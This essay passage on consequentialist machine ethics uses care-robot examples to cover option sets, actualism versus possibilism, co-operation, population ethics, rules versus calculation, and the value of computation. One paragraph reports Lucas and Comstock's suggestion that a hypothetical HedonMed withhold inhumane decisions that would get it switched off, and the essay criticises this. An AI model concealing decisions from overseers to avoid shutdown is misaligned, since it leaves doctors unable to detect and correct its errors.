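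Gustafsson's wording guarantees a permissible option in any finite set, provided that "better than" has no cycles, but it can still lead to a bad series of choices. Suppose the robot is about to call the nurse but switches to attending to Ben, which is permissible. It then switches back to calling the nurse, which is also permissible, but each of the three people has lost 0.1 points because of the delay. The totals for the late call are 3.25 and 7.6, down from 3.5 and 8, so two permissible switches have led to a result that is worse whatever Ben's points are worth.

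A designer can prevent this by having the robot remember what it has turned down and never choose anything worse. Alternatively, the designer can stipulate that everyone's points are worth the same, which restores a single answer, though one that is only as good as the stipulation.

### What counts as one option?

In 1968 the philosopher Héctor-Neri Castañeda argued that utilitarianism contradicts itself even when all the values are known. Cohen and Timmerman set out his argument in *Actualism, Possibilism, and the Nature of Consequentialism*, and it also applies to a robot. Suppose the best thing the care robot can do is to unlock the medicine cupboard and give Ben his medicine. It ought to do both, so presumably it ought to do each. But on the welfare rule, the robot ought to do something only if that produces more good than any alternative. Unlocking the cupboard and giving the medicine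 must therefore each produce more good than the other, which is impossible.

Lars Bergström, a Swedish philosopher, replied that these two acts are not alternatives, because the robot can do both. In a proper option set, whatever the agent does, it does exactly one of the options. This answers Castañeda, but Bergström had already found a harder problem in 1966. The same act can belong to several proper option sets, and the rule can give it different verdicts in different sets.

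This example adapts one from *Binary act consequentialism* (Gustafsson 2024), with invented numbers. The robot can walk with Ada and talk to her (worth 3), walk with her in silence (worth 1) or stay where it is (worth 2). If it walked with her, it would in fact be silent.

| Option set | Values | Staying put is |
|---|---|---|
| Walk; stay put | 1; 2 | obligatory |
| Walk and talk; walk in silence; stay put | 3; 1; 2 | wrong |

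Both sets are proper, and their values come from the same function. If both sets are relevant, staying put is both obligatory and wrong. If only one is relevant, the verdict depends on which description the programmer happened to choose.

Many consequentialists solve this by allowing only maximally specific acts, which leave nothing for the agent to decide at that moment. Staying put is then wrong. The restriction suits robots better than people, because a robot has a fixed list of movements and sounds it can produce. But specifying every one of them brings back the enormous number of plans that made the computation slow. A designer can reduce that number by grouping movements under labels such as "walk", but the inconsistency then returns.

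Gustafsson defends the opposite solution, which he traces to Bentham. It compares each act only with not doing it. He applies it to a version of Hamlet in which living and marrying Ophelia is worth 3, not living is worth 2, and living without marrying her is worth 1. Hamlet will live and not marry her. Not living is better than what would happen if he lived, so he ought not to live. Marrying Ophelia is better than not marrying her, so he ought to marry her. He can't do both, so he has two incompatible duties, even though the theory includes only one value.

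Gustafsson replies that Hamlet can still avoid doing anything wrong. If Hamlet lived and married Ophelia, it would no longer be true that living leads to the worst outcome, so his duty not to live would disappear. Gustafsson makes a similar reply to an example by Jacob Ross, in which an absent-minded grandfather is about to give arsenic to a child who asked for water. Giving her drain cleaner would be less bad than giving her arsenic, so on this view he ought to give her drain cleaner. He also ought to give her bleach, and he ought to give her ammonia. But he does something wrong unless he gives her water, and Gustafsson thinks a conscientious person would consider all the verdicts together.

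A conscientious person might, but a program that acts on the first obligation it finds could hand over the drain cleaner. To be safe, it would have to look for a combination of acts that breaks no obligation. In these cases that means finding the best combination, so the program might as well compare the combinations from the start.

Tännsjö (1998), in *Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, avoids the paradoxes by leaving option sets out of the definition. A performed action is right if nothing else the agent could have done would have made the world better, and actions that nobody performs are neither right nor wrong. This may be a sound criterion, but a machine has to consider actions before it performs any. In Tännsjö's account of decision-making, a responsible person lists mutually exclusive alternatives that together cover every possibility, and he warns that the list may be simplistic or even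 foolish.

### Should Professor Procrastinate accept?

The robot's silence on its walk with Ada also raises the question of whether an agent should treat its own future behaviour as a fact to plan around or as something it can change. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter gave the standard example in 1986. A journal invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book. It would be best if he accepted and wrote the review, but if he accepted, he would never get round to writing it.

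| What he does | Value |
|---|---|
| Accepts and writes | 10 |
| Declines | 5 |
| Accepts and doesn't write | 0 |

Actualists compare what would in fact happen after each option. Accepting would lead to 0 and declining to 5, so they conclude that he ought to decline. Possibilists compare the best he could do after each option. Accepting makes 10 possible, so they conclude that he ought to accept. Actualists and possibilists give opposite advice even though they use the same three numbers and both maximise.

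Actualism also gives an odd pair of verdicts if the professor can already settle, when he replies, whether he will write. Accepting and writing is then an option worth 10, so he ought to accept and write, yet he ought not to accept. This contradicts Castañeda's assumption that anyone who ought to do two things ought to do each of them, and many actualists are willing to give that assumption up. Dag Prawitz and Fred Westphal had tried to save it by judging each act at the time the agent would do it. Harold Zellner showed in 1973 that this doesn't help if the agent wouldn't do the second act after the first.

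Following the possibilist's advice can lead to a worse outcome. In an example from Cohen and Timmerman, Alice is invited to her former partner's wedding. Going and staying sober is worth 20, going and getting drunk is worth −20, and staying at home to work is worth 15. If she accepts, she will get drunk. A possibilist says she ought to accept, but the outcome will then be 35 units worse than if she had declined. But Timmerman and Cohen object that actualism lets people escape obligations, in this case because of their own bad habits. Van Someren Greve argues that a consequentialist who judges by actual outcomes should reject actualism, because its verdicts conflict with a plausible account of the reasons such a person has. Philosophers have not settled the dispute.

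Winfield's dithering robot was in the professor's position. Setting off towards one endangered robot was a good start to a rescue, but half a second later the rescuer might turn towards the other. A possibilist planner would have started a rescue it wasn't going to finish, while an actualist planner would have predicted its own dithering and perhaps not started.

Unlike the professor, engineers can remove the disagreement by building a machine that finishes what it starts, because accepting then leads to 10 on either view. The disagreement returns if someone else may interrupt or reprogram the machine. The expected form of the rule then gives a natural answer. If the machine has a probability p of completing the job, accepting is worth 10p, so it should accept if p is above one half. This treats the machine's later behaviour like any other uncertain event, which is closer to actualism. A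 possibilist would object if the machine could decide to finish. *Probabilism* proposes an alternative to both views for agents whose future choices are still open.

### Can an agent always comply?

Gustafsson's 2019 argument is more surprising because it involves only two mutually exclusive options. You can become an investment banker or a voluntary worker. You are selfish, so you will choose banking, get rich and do little good with the money, an outcome worth 1. If you volunteered instead, the outcome would be worth 2, so banking is wrong.

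But you would have volunteered only if you had been less selfish, and then you could have gone into banking and given the money away, which would have been worth 3. So if you had volunteered, that would have been wrong too, which means you act wrongly whichever option you take.

| | What you actually do | If you had volunteered | What the less selfish you could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career | Banking | Volunteering | Banking |
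| Value | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The obvious reply is to imagine you making the other choice with your character unchanged. If a selfish volunteer had become a banker, they would have kept the money, so banking would still be worth 1 and volunteering would be permissible. Gustafsson answers that it is implausible to judge volunteering by a case in which you act against your own beliefs and desires. One could also reply that selfish banking and generous banking are different acts. He answers that generous banking isn't open to you as you are, so banking remains wrong, and volunteering would still have been wrong if you had done it.

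A third reply is that you would have faced a different choice if you had been less selfish, since the outcomes would have been different. In the choice you actually face, volunteering is better than banking, so there is a right answer. Gustafsson thinks this misses the point, because you would no longer be in that situation if you took the right option. The reply seems stronger than he allows, because it still correctly implies that a selfish person would do more good by volunteering than by selfish banking. But it can't guarantee that everyone who volunteers will have done the best they could.

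The argument applies to the version of the rule that judges actions by what would really happen. A machine that uses its own estimates of expected welfare can avoid the problem. If the care robot had called the nurse instead of going to Ada, it would have done so because different sensor readings had led it to estimate that calling the nurse had the highest expected welfare. As long as the program works correctly, the machine chooses the act with the highest expected welfare on its estimates at the time, so it always complies with its decision procedure, even if no available act would satisfy the criterion of rightness.

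### Two people, two buttons

The discussion so far has involved one agent. Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, considers two, Whiff and Poof, who can each push a button or leave it alone. Neither can influence the other.

| | Poof pushes | Poof doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff doesn't push | 0 | 6 |

If neither pushes, Whiff and Poof have each done the best they could given what the other did, because pushing alone would have lowered the value from 6 to 0. Both have followed the welfare rule, but the result is 4 below the best possible. They would also have followed the rule if both had pushed, so it permits the best result but doesn't guarantee it.

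Some utilitarians have found it obvious that two sensible, well-meaning people would push. Regan agrees that it may be obvious, but not because of the rule, since both people also satisfy the rule if neither pushes, which is obviously worse. A commenter on *Co-operative Utilitarianism* (2010), a blog post about the book, suggests that Whiff and Poof could talk to each other. The blogger replies that they could agree to push and then both perversely not push, and each would still have done what was best given what the other did.

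The expected form of the rule helps if each agent thinks the other is likely enough to push. If Whiff thinks Poof will push with probability p, pushing is worth 10p and not pushing is worth 6(1 − p), so he should push if p is above 0.375. Two machines that have no information about each other and assign a 50% chance will both push. Two machines that have learned to assign a 30% chance will both refrain, and each will then have more evidence that the other is unlikely to push.

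In another of Regan's examples, the outcome is worth 3 if both agents push, 4 if exactly one pushes and 0 if neither does. The agents can reach the best result only by acting differently, which is difficult for two copies of the same program with the same information. If each copy pushes with probability q, the average value is 3q² + 8q(1 − q), which peaks at 3.2 when q = 0.8. To get 4 every time, the copies need a way to tell themselves apart, such as serial numbers and a convention that the copy with the lower number pushes.

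Della Foresta's two cars have the same difficulty. The option he calls obligatory requires B to leave the road and A to take its lane, so neither car can choose it alone. His table omits the outcomes if only one car acts, so the numbers of people harmed below are invented.

| | B stays in its lane | B leaves the road |
|---|---|---|
| A stays in its lane | 6 | 7 |
| A swerves into B's lane | 8 | 1 |

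If B stays, A does better to stay, since swerving would harm eight people instead of six. If A stays, B does better to stay, since leaving the road would only add its own passenger to the injured. Both cars can therefore follow the rule and harm six people when they could have harmed one. Della Foresta writes that outcomes are best if and only if all machines share a commitment to impartial consequentialism. The example refutes the "if" part of that claim, because two impartial machines with the same values and perfect information about each other's actions can still get the second-best result.

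### Finding out who will co-operate

Regan's remedy is a rule he calls co-operative utilitarianism. Each agent first identifies the others who are willing and able to co-operate in producing the best consequences. It then does its part in the best plan for that group, given what everyone outside the group will do. If Poof is stubborn and won't push, Whiff should recognise this and not push either. If both are co-operators, they recognise each other and push.

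Any group of agents that follows this rule, whatever its size, achieves the best result it can. Regan calls this property adaptability and proves that no rule that only picks out acts can have it. The button case shows why, assuming each agent always has some way to comply. When Poof doesn't push, an adaptable rule must let Whiff comply by not pushing, because pushing would lead to 0. Likewise, it must let Poof comply by not pushing when Whiff doesn't push. Both can then comply by not pushing, which gets them only 6. To be adaptable, a rule must also govern how agents decide.

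The remedy has several costs:

- The agents have to form correct beliefs about one another's intentions, about one another's understanding of the situation, and about whether the others have identified them correctly. If any of them makes a mistake, the rest must drop that agent from the group and work out the plan again. Regan suggests that in practice an agent can estimate how many others will co-operate without identifying them.
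- All this takes time. A comment under *Co-operative Utilitarianism* imagines a button that works only briefly, so that agents who stop to identify co-operators always miss it. Cars about to crash are in much the same position.
- The way an agent decides can itself do harm. Regan imagines a mad telepath who will blow up a department store if Whiff uses the co-operative procedure. He concludes that no theory can guarantee the best consequences in every case, since rules that only pick out acts fail when agents need to co-ordinate, and rules that require a way of deciding fail when that way of deciding has bad effects.

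These drawbacks are probably smaller for machines than for people. Two cars that can verify that they run the same software have more information about each other's plans than Whiff and Poof could, and their makers can agree on conventions in advance. Telepaths are not a serious concern for cars, but impostors could be, because a car that falsely reported that it would leave the road could cause A to swerve into it.

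Another approach is to treat the pair as an agent with duties of its own. Tännsjö argues that if individuals and groups all do what the welfare rule requires, the outcome is the best possible. Whiff and Poof as a pair ought to push, so if neither does, the pair has acted wrongly even though neither member has. *Co-operative Utilitarianism* objects that individuals make decisions and sets of people don't. This is a fair objection for people, but a single program could control both cars and choose among the four cells of the table, and it would select the one in which B leaves the road.

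A central program has more to compute. With three possible manoeuvres for each car, ten cars have 59,049 joint plans and thirty have about 2 × 10¹⁴. The program also can't control cars outside the system. Hayward (2023), in *Doing Our Best*, points out that an agent's options depend on what other moral agents will do, which depends partly on what they think they ought to do. Hayward concludes that utilitarians should accept two fundamental kinds of reason, one for acting well as an individual and one for playing one's part in a team. Baum (2025), in *Doing Wrong with Others*, likewise proposes a consequentialism for several agents at once. But if there are two fundamental kinds of reason, they may conflict, which a theory with a single value was supposed to prevent.

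### Choices that affect how many people exist

Total and average welfare always rank options the same way when the number of people is fixed, because the average is the total divided by that number. They can disagree when a choice affects how many people will live. Suppose a planning machine has two policies to choose from:

| Policy | People | Welfare of each | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
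| Small population | 1,000 | 80 | 80,000 | 80 |
| Large population | 100,000 | 1 | 100,000 | 1 |

A machine that maximises the total chooses a hundred thousand lives that are barely worth living over a thousand excellent ones. Derek Parfit called this kind of result the "repugnant conclusion". A machine that maximises the average avoids it but makes other choices that are at least as hard to accept. If 100 people are suffering at −10 each, adding another 100 who suffer at −5 raises the average from −10 to −7.5. The machine would therefore add them, even though this helps nobody.

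A cleverer formula can't avoid every such problem. Gustaf Arrhenius, a Swedish philosopher, has proved a series of impossibility theorems about ranking populations. One of them shows that no ranking satisfies these three conditions:

- **Dominance.** If two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first has the same welfare, which is higher than anyone's in the second, the first is better.
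- **Quantity.** For any population in which everyone has the same positive welfare, some larger population at a slightly lower positive level is at least as good.
- **Quality.** There is some population of people with excellent lives that is at least as good as any population, however large, of people whose lives are barely worth living.

Suppose that a life at level 100 is excellent and that lives at levels 1 and 2 are barely worth living. The argument starts with the population at level 100 that the quality condition describes. By the quantity condition, some larger population at level 99 is at least as good, then some still larger one at 98, and so on. After 99 steps, this gives a huge population at level 1 that is at least as good as the one at level 100. By dominance, the same number of people at level 2 would be better still. So a population of lives barely worth living is better than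 the original population at level 100, which contradicts the quality condition.

The proof assumes that small steps lead from an excellent life to a poor one, and that if X is at least as good as Y and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. Some philosophers reject one of these assumptions. The second always holds for a machine that ranks outcomes with a value function, because numbers are ordered in this way. Maximising the total violates the quality condition, since 1,000 people with welfare 100 have less total welfare than 50,001 people with welfare 2. Maximising the average violates the quantity condition, because a population with welfare 99 has a lower average than one with welfare 100, however many people it contains.

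The total still ranks every finite population without contradiction, though not the endless streams of generations considered earlier. Della Foresta is right that a machine with one value function doesn't have to weigh competing values when it acts. But somebody has to weigh the number of lives against their quality when choosing the function, and the machine will apply that judgment even where its designers would find the result appalling.

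The computer scientist Peter Eckersley drew a more radical conclusion in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019). He argued that machines making high-stakes decisions about human lives should be uncertain about their objectives instead of having a definite objective function. They could either leave some outcomes unranked or give probabilities to several complete rankings. He also showed that impossibility theorems set a minimum for this uncertainty. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the three conditions above, so the probabilities of violating each must add up to at least 1. The machine must therefore give at least one condition a probability of a third or more of being violated.

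An uncertain machine can detect that the planning choice is contested and refer it to a person, which is an advantage over one that confidently chooses the large population. But this gives up Della Foresta's promise of a verdict without supervision. To keep that promise, the machine has to turn its uncertainty into a choice. Suppose it gives total and average welfare a 50% chance each of being the right measure and averages the scores. The large population then gets 50,000.5 and the small one 40,040, so total welfare decides the result only because its numbers are bigger. Putting both measures on a common scale might change the result, but each population would still get a single score, and Arrhenius's theorem also applies to the ranking those scores produce.

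## Should the machine calculate, or follow rules?

A machine often can't work out what the welfare rule requires, because the search takes too long, nobody knows the effects, or people disagree about the value function. A defender of the rule can accept this, keep maximal welfare as the criterion of rightness, and give the machine a simpler decision procedure.

### Sailors and almanacs

Nineteenth-century critics complained that nobody has time to weigh the effects of an action on general happiness before acting. Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1863), replied that people have had all of human history to learn which kinds of action tend to do good. He compared moral rules to the Nautical Almanac, a book of tables that gives the positions of the sun, moon and stars. Navigation depends on astronomy, but sailors use these tables instead of doing the calculations at sea.

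Henry Sidgwick applied a similar thought to motives. In *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, he wrote that people should always obey reason, but that this doesn't mean consciously moral motives should dominate without limit. For example, a nurse who is fond of a patient may look after him better than one who is trying to maximise welfare.

Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, used the distinction to defend act-utilitarianism more generally. Some critics had argued that the theory must be wrong because applying it is impractical or leads to paradoxes. Bales answered that they had confused the criterion with the procedure.

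The philosopher R. M. Hare described in 1981 how calculation and rules could be combined. He imagined an "archangel" with unlimited knowledge, great speed and no bias, who would calculate every time. Real people, he argued, need firm general principles for everyday use, and should calculate only to choose those principles or to settle conflicts between them. Peter Railton added in 1984 that a good consequentialist may seldom think about consequences. Such a person might visit his wife simply because he loves her, provided that he would change his way of life if he came to believe that it made the world worse. A robot could similarly follow fixed rules while a separate program checks the results and revises the rules.

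If the standard of right action is separate from the decision procedure, an agent can act wrongly by following the best procedure. Hooker (2020), in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, gives the example of an employee whose boss asks whether she left work early. Nobody saw her leave, and the truth will only cause friction, so lying has the higher expected value. But the best decision procedure for her includes a rule against lying, and by following it she does what the welfare standard counts as wrong. Similarly, engineers could be right to give a robot a rule, and the robot could still act wrongly by following it.

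### Would a fast, unbiased machine need rules?

Hare's archangel is rather like a good computer. *Decision Procedures for Artificial Moral Agents*, a short 2023 workshop paper, argues that the right procedure depends on an agent's capacities, so some machines should make decisions differently from people. It connects this with the paradox of hedonism, in which people who aim directly at their own happiness often end up with less of it. A robot that feels no enjoyment doesn't have this problem, so it can aim directly at Ada's enjoyment.

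Whether a machine should calculate depends on whether the reasons against people doing so also apply to it. Hooker's four main reasons are ignorance, the time and effort calculating takes, bias, and people's need to be able to trust one another. He thinks each is enough to rule out calculation as an everyday procedure for people.

Speed helps most by shortening the time a decision takes. In Hooker's example, someone spends months choosing between two cheap bicycles and meanwhile loses 45 minutes a day by walking to work, a loss that outweighs the benefit of choosing the better one. A computer could compare the published details in a second, but it would have to wait as long as anyone else for facts nobody has recorded, such as how each bicycle rides after a year. Similarly, when the aim is to maximise welfare, a faster processor can list more options and trace more consequences, but it doesn't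 reveal how much Ada values company.

A robot has no interests of its own to favour, but its data can bias it. If Ada complains often and Ben rarely does, a program trained on complaints will rate Ada's suffering as greater than Ben's.

With trust, however, better calculation can make the problem worse. Suppose Ada confides in the robot 50 times a year, and each conversation is worth 1 to her. On one occasion, secretly telling her daughter what she said would raise total welfare by 3, so a calculating robot tells. But if Ada knows that the robot passes on secrets whenever doing so raises total welfare, she will stop confiding in it and lose 50. A robot with a strict rule of confidentiality would forgo the gain of 3 but avoid this loss. Calculating the effects of each disclosure more carefully doesn't help, because Ada is reacting to how the robot makes decisions, and one more secret disclosure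 doesn't change that. A faster machine would also find more occasions on which breaking a confidence raises total welfare.

Francis and Karhu, in *Getting machines to do your dirty work*, similarly point out that people can know in advance how an autonomous system will behave and can change what they do as a result. They use this to argue that it is sometimes permissible to program a machine to do something that would be wrong for a person to do. A possible example is a delivery robot that never hands over its parcel to a thief, even one who threatens to smash an expensive machine. Giving up the parcel might be the better choice once a thief has made the threat, but thieves who know how the robot is programmed have no reason to make it.

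Machines might also need different rules. Hooker argues that the best moral rules for people are fairly few, simple and undemanding, because complicated rules take effort to teach and few people will accept rules that require great sacrifices for strangers. Engineers can copy a million-line rule book from one robot to another with almost no effort, and they don't have to persuade the robot to accept it. But the rules still have to be simple enough for the people around the robot, because Ada can't rely on a rule she doesn't understand.

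Rules are useful for at least two reasons. They save calculation, and they let other people know what to expect. Faster computation makes saving calculation less important, but people still need to know what to expect.

### Storing the best answer

Stenseke and Balkenius, in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms* (2022), measured how much calculation a rule can save. Their simulated world has ten situations, each with a set of possible actions, and each action has a value drawn at random between −40 and +40. The agent can discover these values only by performing the actions. They ran three algorithms for 300 decisions each and counted the steps each decision took.

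| Algorithm | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ConsExplore | Try every action, then compare all the recorded values at each decision | Reaches the best values |
| ConsExploit | Repeat an action that has turned out to have a positive value | Reaches acceptable values with much less computation |
| ConsExploreDeo | Try every action, then store the best one as a rule for that situation | Reaches the best values at a twentieth of ConsExplore's cost |

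All three began to settle after about 100 decisions. The rule saved so much calculation because nothing in this world changes. ConsExplore repeatedly compares the same recorded numbers and gets the same answer, whereas ConsExploreDeo looks the answer up. Stenseke and Balkenius describe the second method as a hybrid of consequentialism and deontology, but the stored rule is only the saved result of a calculation. It would not make the agent keep a promise when breaking it would be better. It also differs from rule consequentialism as Hooker defines it, which selects rules by what would happen if everyone accepted them.

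In a changing world, a stored rule can go out of date. ConsExplore would have the same problem, because it never retests an action after recording its value. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often a machine should recalculate.

A simple model gives an idea. Suppose a full recalculation costs R units of welfare, and there is a small chance q before each decision that the world changes and makes the rule worse than the best action by L. If the robot recalculates every n decisions, its average loss per decision is about

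R/n + qL(n − 1)/2

The first term is the average loss from recalculating, and the second is the average loss from using an outdated rule. Their sum is lowest when n is about √(2R/(qL)). If R = 5, q = 0.001 and L = 4, the robot should recalculate every 50 decisions, for an average loss of about 0.2, compared with 5 if it recalculated every time. If R falls a hundredfold to 0.05, the robot should recalculate every five decisions. The robot should recalculate more often as R falls, but R must be very small before it should drop the rule and calculate every decision.

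The way the agents learned is a bigger obstacle to using this method in a care home. With five actions in each situation, an agent that tries everything performs 50 actions, and on average about seven of them have a value of −30 or worse. Stenseke and Balkenius say that such exploration suits only settings where no action is devastating. A doctor who tried all three of Jackson's drugs would kill the patient. A real robot would have to learn from simulations or records of others' actions, and its rules would depend on how accurate those were.

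Stenseke and Balkenius also doubt that the saving would matter much in a real self-driving car. Comparing a few outcomes may take very little time compared with processing the sensor data, and training the system may take far more computation than either.

### An option that is good enough

ConsExploit satisfices, since it accepts any action with a positive value. Lucas and Comstock criticise EthEl in *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* and imagine a satisficing successor called HedonMed, which would look for all the satisfactory courses of action and take any one of them. They count a decision as adequate if it increases happiness for some people "without costing anyone unhappiness".

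None of the care robot's three options passes the test. Attending to Ada leaves Ben worse off by 4, attending to Ben leaves Ada worse off by 1, and calling the nurse leaves the nurse worse off by 1. Doing nothing also fails, because nobody gains. The test works only when no one's interests conflict, and in those cases there is little need for a moral theory.

Lucas and Comstock's own example shows the same difficulty. A medicine can either relieve Paul's small, tolerable pain or save Peter's life. They write that a doctor who follows their theory will not hesitate to put Peter first, but neither way of applying the test gives Peter priority. Giving him the medicine fails the test when compared with giving it to Paul, because Paul is left in pain. It passes when compared with giving the medicine to nobody, but so does giving it to Paul, since Peter would have died anyway.

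They also describe a right choice as one that no informed, reasonable person who regards everyone as equal could reject. This seems more promising, because the nurse could hardly object to one call when two patients need help. But this test is different from maximising, and a machine would need to know what counts as reasonable to apply it. In their last sentence, they return to maximising by giving machines the duty "to produce the greatest good".

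The usual version of satisficing sets a threshold for total welfare. The care robot's options total 2, 4 and 5, so a threshold of 3 permits attending to Ben or calling the nurse, and a threshold of 6 permits nothing. ConsExploit, as Stenseke and Balkenius print it, also selects no action if it has tried every action in a situation and none has a positive value. A threshold of "at most one point below the best" always permits something, but the robot must first find the best option, which satisficing was supposed to make unnecessary.

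A threshold of 3 also lets the robot attend to Ben when it already knows that calling the nurse would do more good. This is hard to justify, because the robot can't claim a right to save some effort, as a person might.

Satisficing makes more sense as a rule for when to stop looking. Suppose the values of unexamined options are spread evenly between −40 and +40, and examining each one reduces welfare by c units because people are waiting. If the best option found so far has value r, examining one more raises the best value by (40 − r)²/160 on average. The robot should stop once this gain is no larger than c.

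| Cost of examining an option | Accept an option worth at least | Average number examined |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 27.4 | 6.3 |
| 0.1 | 36 | 20 |

Accepting any option worth more than zero, as ConsExploit does, is the best policy here only if examining each option uses up as much as 10 units. If it uses up only a hundredth of that, the machine should wait for an option worth at least 36, but it should still stop before examining them all.

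### Rules with a calculator in reserve

In 2020 the philosopher William Bauer proposed a two-level machine, based on Hare's theory, with a set of established moral rules and a utility calculator. He was responding to Don Howard and Ioan Muntean, who had designed a machine that would learn virtues, meaning stable dispositions to act well. Bauer argued that a rule-based utilitarian machine could have the main advantages of theirs plus others, and suggested that neural networks might help it find new rules.

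Calculating expected welfare gives the machine a way to settle conflicts between rules, a problem that had troubled both Gips and Della Foresta. Suppose Ada tells a robot in confidence that she has been saving up her sleeping pills. The rule of confidentiality requires silence and the rule against allowing harm requires a warning, so the robot compares the expected welfare of each. Hooker opposes settling conflicts this way, partly because people would lose confidence in the rules. Bauer replies that confidence is not an issue for machines. He is right about the robot's confidence, but Ada's still matters, and the rule of confidentiality protects her very little if any minor conflict lets the robot go back to calculating.

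Hooker's own solution is to include in his best set of rules an overriding rule to prevent disasters, which permits breaking a promise or telling a lie only when the alternative is very bad. Ada could predict that a robot with this rule would warn the nurse about the pills but would not pass on gossip for a gain of 3.

HedonMed reverses the order, calculating by default and using rules of thumb only when its clock shows that it can't finish in time. Once it completes the calculation, it replaces the rules' answer with the result. Many planning problems are too large for any known method to solve exactly in the time available, so HedonMed would often follow its rules of thumb. In small problems it would finish, and would then keep Ada's secrets only when doing so had a satisfactory result.

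Lucas and Comstock want HedonMed to consider how people will react. If it reached a decision so inhumane that everyone would agree to switch the machine off, it would have a decisive reason not to announce that decision. This might stop HedonMed from doing something terrible, but it would also hide from doctors the decisions that would show them something was wrong with the machine.

Serafimova's *Moral Challenges for Bauer's Project of a Two-level Utilitarian AMA* (2022) criticises both Bauer's design and Howard and Muntean's, and traces their problems to the complicated relationship between human cognition and moral reasoning. A machine can have the right rules and still fail to recognise when one applies, for example if it mistakes Ada's remark about the pills for a joke.

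### Do moral duties apply to robots?

*There is no 'I' in 'Robot'* (Grau, 2009) argues that objections to utilitarianism count against utilitarian robots only when they concern the people an agent affects, rather than the agent itself. Its main example is the film *I, Robot*, in which a robot can save either a detective, with a 45% chance of success, or a young girl, with an 11% chance. It saves the detective, who never forgives it. To maximise expected welfare, the robot should have tried to save the girl only if she had more than about four times as much welfare ahead of her as he did. Grau thinks the detective objects to the robot calculating at all.

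Bernard Williams objected that utilitarianism threatens people's integrity because it requires them to set aside the commitments that give their lives meaning. Grau replies that a robot needn't have any such commitments. He adds that it may be wrong to build a robot with a life of its own and then require it to sacrifice that life to impartial calculation.

John Rawls objected that utilitarianism ignores the separateness of persons, since it lets gains to some people make up for harm to others. Grau illustrates this with a doctor who kills a healthy but lonely patient and uses his organs to save five people. The patient suffers the same wrong whether the doctor is a human or a robot, so Grau concludes that robots should not treat people this way. However, he thinks it could be right for some future robots to sacrifice one of their own to save many other robots, if they could feel but had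 no individual identity.

A firm rule against killing patients would protect the lonely man in practice. It wouldn't fully answer Rawls, because the welfare standard justifies the rule only by its effect on total welfare. If the designers became convinced that removing the rule would raise the total, they would have no reason to keep it.

In 2017 Brian Talbot, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Grau. They argued that moral duties apply only to agents and that robots are not agents in the relevant sense, so a robot that kills one person to save five violates no duty, just as a landslide violates none. We would still prefer a landslide that kills one person to one that kills five. They concluded that robots should act as consequentialism recommends, even if consequentialism is the wrong theory for people.

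But robots, unlike landslides, have builders, and builders have duties. Talbot and his co-authors accept that it can be wrong to build a robot that acts as it should. A hospital that installed an organ-harvesting robot would have done something wrong, even if the robot had not. The case for a car that minimises deaths is stronger, because nobody knows in advance who will be in danger. If six people are equally likely to be the one in the left lane, each has a 1/6 chance of dying if the car is programmed to hit that person and a 5/6 chance if it is programmed to hit the other five, so all six have reason to want the first program. The same arithmetic seems to favour the organ-harvesting robot, but people who knew about the robot would avoid the hospital.

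The landslide comparison also depends on what robots are like. *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI* (Jenkins and Purves, 2016) discusses the common worry that robots will lack capacities that human moral decisions require, such as empathy. A robot that acquired those capacities might become an agent with duties of its own. Even if the argument succeeds, it supports robots that bring about good outcomes, and they may do that best by following rules.

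### When is more calculation worthwhile?

A two-level machine has to decide when to calculate and when to follow rules. The British statistician I. J. Good suggested in the 1970s that a rational agent should maximise expected utility after deducting for the time and effort spent thinking. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned this idea into a method for computer programs around 1990. They treated each computation as an action, whose benefit comes from the chance that it will change what the agent does.

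Let r be the result of a computation and C the welfare lost through the delay. The value of the computation is

E[maxₐ EW(a | r)] − maxₐ EW(a) − C

The first term is the expected welfare of the option that will look best afterwards, averaged over the computation's possible results. The second is the expected welfare of the option that looks best now.

Suppose the care robot is about to call the nurse, which it expects to be worth 5, and it estimates that attending to Ben is worth 4. Another simulation has a 20% chance of raising the estimate for Ben to 8 and an 80% chance of lowering it to 3. If the estimate rises, the robot will go to Ben. Otherwise it will call the nurse. Its expected welfare after the simulation is 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.6, an improvement of 0.6. The robot should run the simulation if the delay reduces welfare by less than 0.6 and call the nurse immediately if it reduces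 welfare by more. A simulation that could raise the estimate for Ben only to 4.9 would be worthless, however accurate it was, because it couldn't change the decision.

A robot that evaluates one computation at a time can stop computing too early. Suppose attending to Ben is worth 2 plus two unknown amounts, each equally likely to be 0 or 2, so its expected value is again 4. Checking one amount can raise this to 5 at most, which only ties with calling the nurse, so neither check has any value by itself. But there is a 1/4 chance that both amounts are 2, which would make attending to Ben worth 6, or 1 more than calling the nurse. Doing both checks therefore gains 0.25 on average, before subtracting the loss from the delay.

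Russell and Wefald knew that this one-step method could fail, but they tested it on Othello. In 1989 they reported that their program soundly beat a standard search program while examining far fewer positions. Both programs evaluated positions with the same formula, so the difference came from choosing which positions to examine. This would be harder for a care robot, which would have to learn from experience how much a simulation tends to change its estimates, and predict how much the delay will hurt Ada and Ben.

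### A regress, and a way out

Working out the value of a computation is itself a computation. If the robot checked whether each computation was worth doing before starting it, each check would need a check of its own, so the robot would never finish and Ada and Ben would be left waiting.

In 1995, Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed judging whole programs instead of individual decisions. A program is "bounded optimal" if no other program that fits on the same machine would do better on average in the environments where the machine will work. Such a program needn't justify each step before taking it. If a quick rule for when to stop calculating gives the best results overall, the program uses that rule.

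This applies the welfare standard to programs, much as Hare applied it to principles. Hooker explains why the standard should be total value and not the number of right acts. Suppose two procedures each produce 1,000 acts. The first produces 990 of the best possible acts, worth 10 each, and 10 disasters, worth −1,000 each. The second produces 1,000 acts that are all slightly worse than the best, worth 9 each. The first procedure totals −100 and the second 9,000. An engineer who tested robots only by how often they chose the best option would wrongly pick the first.

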